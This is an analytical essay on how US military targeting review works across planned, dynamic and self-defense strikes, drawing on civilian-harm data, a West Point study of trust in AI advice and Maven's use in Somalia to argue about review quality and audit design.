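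Misidentification is the error a longer review ought to catch. *“Mistakes” in War*, a law article co-written by the journalist Azmat Khan, draws on more than 1,300 US military assessments of alleged civilian harm in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, which Khan obtained through a lawsuit. The military found misidentification in only 4 percent of the cases it accepted as credible. At the casualty sites New York Times reporters visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Both percentages are well below the majority that the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in 2015. The three sources probably define misidentification differently, so none of the figures is a reliable error rate.

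The article describes two strikes that involved similar mistakes. One was in August 2021, after a suicide bomber killed nearly 200 people outside Kabul's airport, when a US drone struck a car that officers believed was carrying another bomb. The strike killed an aid worker and nine other civilians. Seven of the ten dead were children, KTVZ reports. Observers had seen someone carefully load a package, the car stop at a Taliban checkpoint, and a gate open and close behind it, and they took all of this as evidence of a plot. The car appears to have been a target of opportunity, and the fear of a second bombing made the decision urgent.

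The other strike hit two homes in Mosul in September 2015, killing four civilians and injuring two. Analysts had decided the site was an Islamic State coordination center, partly because up to seven men stood outside and some opened and closed a gate for cars. Nobody saw any weapons, but the analysts considered that normal because the group's members often hid them. The analysts had studied the site long enough to give it a specific function, which suggests a planned strike.

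In both cases people interpreted a gate as a sign of hostile activity. A longer review helps little if the reviewers treat the absence of weapons as consistent with their theory, but it can help if they use the time to gather evidence. The later assessment of the Mosul strike suggested that more video might have made a difference.

Strikes on fixed sites can also kill many people at once. In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). One hit a port. Planners usually know about a port in advance, as they did about the building in Minab, so it was probably a planned target. Planned strikes could therefore account for fewer incidents than dynamic strikes but more deaths.

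### Why the comparison is confounded

Dynamic strikes differ from planned ones in where they happen as well as in how staff review them. In the invented figures below, strikes harm civilians 5 percent of the time in open country and 30 percent of the time in towns, whether planned or dynamic.

| | Strikes in open country | Strikes in towns | Strikes that harm civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 planned strikes | 80, of which 4 harm civilians | 20, of which 6 harm civilians | 10 |
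| 100 dynamic strikes | 20, of which 1 harms civilians | 80, of which 24 harm civilians | 25 |

Dynamic strikes look two and a half times as dangerous as deliberate ones, even though the class itself makes no difference. Urgency also makes dynamic strikes look more dangerous, because a commander whose troops are under fire may accept a risk to civilians that the same commander would refuse for a depot that will still be there next week.

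But a researcher could also correct for too much. If planners drop a target in a town because the collateral damage estimate is high, planned strikes will end up in safer places as a result of the review. Comparing only strikes in similar places would leave out that benefit.

Harm is also hard to measure, and the errors probably differ between classes. McNerney and colleagues report that military sources helped identify 168 of the 191 incidents in the Joint Staff review, but outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the casualties. The military was better at noticing small incidents in the open or in vehicles than deaths inside buildings, where one strike can kill many people. Drone video cannot show bodies under a collapsed roof. In Afghanistan in 2010, video assessments missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later found them.

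Planned strikes probably hit buildings more often. If so, official figures will make them look safer than they are. The missing video of self-defense strikes would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The gaps between official and outside counts are large enough to hide almost any difference between classes. For Syria in 2019, the US military counted 21 civilian deaths from its operations, while outside estimates ranged from 490 to 1,118.

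Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Larry Lewis, a former State and Defense Department adviser, told the Times that civilian casualty rates were ten times higher in Syria than in Afghanistan. Waldman and Paradis suggest this may be because US forces in Syria relied more on partners' reports of what they were bombing. A partner's mistaken report could also affect a planned strike if it had gone into the target's file.

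A fair test would match strikes by type of target, surroundings and urgency, include targets that staff rejected, and measure harm on the ground. The published reviews do not do this. They support the claim that planned targets had better paperwork, but they do not establish how many lives the better paperwork saved.

### Relying on a category with fewer approvals

Waldman and Paradis see the main problem as units skipping the targeting process, rather than the process failing when units used it. Under the standing rules of engagement, US forces may strike in self-defense when they face a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. These strikes need fewer approvals because a unit under attack may not have time for even the shortened dynamic process. One Air Force officer told the Times that self-defense strikes made up about 80 percent of US sorties against the Islamic State by late 2018.

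That is one officer's estimate, and it probably overlaps with Smith's 85 percent for dynamic strikes, since many people would count a self-defense strike as dynamic. If so, Smith's figure includes many strikes that never went through the full six steps.

The two main examples come from the Times's reporting. In 2017, US aircraft bombed Syria's Tabqa Dam, which was reportedly on a no-strike list, and in March 2019 a strike at Baghuz killed dozens of civilians. Special operations forces reportedly invoked self-defense on behalf of Syrian partners, and both strikes surprised the air operations center that was supposed to direct the campaign. Waldman and Paradis say it is unclear whether the dam strike counted as self-defense or dynamic targeting.

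The Pentagon's inspector general gave a more favorable account in May 2021, finding that Central Command had followed its procedures for strikes and casualty reporting. Both accounts could be true if those procedures gave units wide discretion to invoke self-defense.

The category has a legitimate use. In 2018, 40 American special operators held off about 500 attackers at Deir al-Zour in Syria with the help of air strikes and suffered no casualties. The threat was immediate, US forces had identified it themselves, and the orders appear to have gone through the air operations center.

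Self-defense is not one of the four classes, which complicates the dispute over machine nominations. A headquarters could correctly label every nomination as scheduled, on-call, unscheduled or unanticipated, and the largest drop in review could still come from a decision to invoke self-defense.

Waldman and Paradis propose an automatic audit after any strike that bypasses the standard process, and cite an Israeli Supreme Court ruling as precedent. The audit would not slow down a unit under fire. Knowing that someone would examine the strike would give officers a reason not to apply the category too broadly.

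Such an audit would depend on records, which are poorest for the strikes it would cover. McNerney and colleagues report that after one intense series of strikes in Iraq, a team of ten had to piece together three days of operations to find out whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building. Staff also rotate out, and commands store their data in different systems. US Africa Command stopped publicly sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). The command may still make them internally.

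Software could make audits easier by recording each step as it happens, but it could also make it easier for officers to choose a target's class. If staff can complete a file in ten minutes, an officer can either add a newly found battery to the target list before striking it or treat it as a target of opportunity. The officer might choose the faster process to avoid a board, or the list so that the strike looks better reviewed. The officer could do this in good faith, because people under pressure tend to find the quicker reading of a rule convincing.

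If only one label triggered an audit, staff would then have a reason to use another. A headquarters could avoid this by auditing a random sample from every class, plus all self-defense strikes and all targets whose class changed in the last few hours. If it made 300 strikes a day, sampled 5 percent of them and spent four staff-hours on each sampled strike, the random part of the audit would take 60 staff-hours a day. That is a lot for a small staff but modest for a force making that many strikes.

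### The West Point experiment

A review can also fail because the reviewer gives the software's advice too much or too little weight. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point for both errors in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

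Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

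The main results cover the easier rounds in which an AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 229 of 516 trials (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 trials (45.1%) |

The cadets over-trusted the AI less than half as often as the public did, but under-trusted it just as often. The percentages are shares of all these trials, including those in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues separately analyzed the trials in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The predicted chance of following the wrong advice was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

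This is encouraging about future officers, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They were also better at the task from the start, answering 77 percent correctly in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public. The adjustment accounts for that, but not for every way West Point selects its students. The three-year gap also matters, because people had far more experience with AI in 2025 than in 2022.

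The test was also very different from validating a target. Participants could check the aircraft against a guide, but an officer may have no such guide to whether a building is an arms depot. Participants saw ten cases, while an officer may see several hundred in a shift. The test could not measure errors of omission, such as missing a school because the software did not flag it. Some participants who rejected correct advice may have been confident in their own identification without distrusting the AI.

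Rejecting a machine's good advice can kill civilians, though debates about AI targeting focus mostly on over-trust. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source as well tested, 8.5 percent of the time against 4.6 percent. Giving such a source more weight is sensible if the description is accurate. Whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. A target's class might influence a reviewer in the same way, since an officer who hears "planned" may assume others have already checked the target carefully. Kahn and colleagues did not test this, but an experiment could give officers identical files with different labels.

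### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after the military introduced Maven's computer vision there in December 2017, a date taken from Katrina Manson's reporting. Airwars collects local news and social media reports of strikes that people attribute to US forces, and calculates a minimum number of civilian deaths. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts, from which the last row of the table is calculated.

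| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The increase in that rate accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but it is based on only about nine such strikes in the earlier period and somewhat more than 30 in the later one, so the rise could easily be chance.

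Several other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The Nation reports that fewer agencies had to vet an attack, and that the military could now strike anyone it considered a member of the armed group al-Shabab, even if they did not threaten the United States. Lower-level commanders could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

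These changes came nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes the old rules with the new ones. The War Horse reports that the Obama administration had also widened the authority for strikes in 2016, to protect American and African troops. The data collection also changed about halfway through the "after" period. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information for the years before 2019.

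Above all, the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. A Central Command official said that Maven had helped identify the targets of US strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, which hit more than 85 targets, according to Airwars. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether it had used AI, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). Without that information, researchers cannot compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules.

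The subtitle of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, states that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly answers officials and companies who say Maven protects civilians. But the same counts cannot show that Maven increased harm, and the article acknowledges that other factors contributed.

The rule change is more relevant than Maven's arrival to whether a target's class predicts its review. It lowered the certainty commanders needed before a strike but did not change any target's class. A scheduled target in Somalia could have been subject to stricter civilian protections in January 2017 than an otherwise identical one that summer.

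Shabibi also describes what may be the clearest public example of a machine nomination during an operation. In October 2019, US forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm laborers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

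If nobody had expected the vehicle, it was an unanticipated target. But an investigator could not learn from that label alone whether anyone had looked inside the vehicle with a better camera, or how long the commander had to decide.

### How many nominations a staff can validate

The time people spend on each target measures review more directly than the target's class does. In a hypothetical case, software nominates 1,000 objects a day and a person must validate each one.

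| Time for each nomination | Staff-hours a day | Reviewers working ten-hour shifts | What a reviewer might manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 100 | 10 | Look at the image, compare it with the file and check one other source |
| 2 minutes | About 33 | 3 or 4 | Look at the image and read a summary |
| 30 seconds | About 8 | 1 | Read the label and the confidence score |

At 30 seconds per target, one officer could validate the whole day's output and record a name and time for each target, but would have little chance of finding a reason to reject one. Validation at that speed is nominal, whether the targets then go on the joint target list or straight to a crew.

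A headquarters can estimate where that point lies. Suppose it has 40 staff-hours, or 2,400 minutes, a day for validation. It can give six minutes each to 400 nominations. If just looking at the image and summary takes two minutes, the limit is 1,200 nominations a day. Above that number, reviewers must leave some for later or approve them without looking at them.

The class does affect how soon the review has to happen. Planned targets can wait, so the same staff could clear a single batch of 1,000 in two and a half days at six minutes each. But if another 1,000 arrive every day, the staff clear only 400 and the queue grows by 600 a day, reaching 4,200 after a week. Continuous nomination therefore uses up the extra time that makes planned targets easier to check. Targets of opportunity cannot wait. If 1,000 a day arrived evenly around the clock, the headquarters would need at least five reviewers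 on duty at every hour, and more when several targets came in together.

Sorting the nominations first would help. A reviewer might spend 30 seconds on each of the 1,000, discard 800, and pass 200 on for a six-minute check. That would take about 28 staff-hours in all. Quick rejections are less dangerous than quick approvals, because software may well find a real launcher again, and nobody can undo a strike on a farm truck. The drawback is that reviewers would miss real targets, and could miss many if officers reject correct advice as readily as the cadets did.

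The 25-person cell that Smith describes in Iraq in 2003 gives a rough comparison with real figures. It handled 3,000 targets in three weeks, or about 143 a day. Assuming each member worked 12 hours every day, the cell spent about two staff-hours on each target, which included developing it and assigning it for attack as well as reviewing it. Even so, a target in the fast process in 2003 may have received 20 times as much human attention as a planned target would get at six minutes.

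A headquarters could test its own reviewers in an exercise. It could mix 20 farm trucks into 1,000 nominations, label half of the trucks planned targets and half unanticipated targets, and count how many trucks in each group the reviewers approve.
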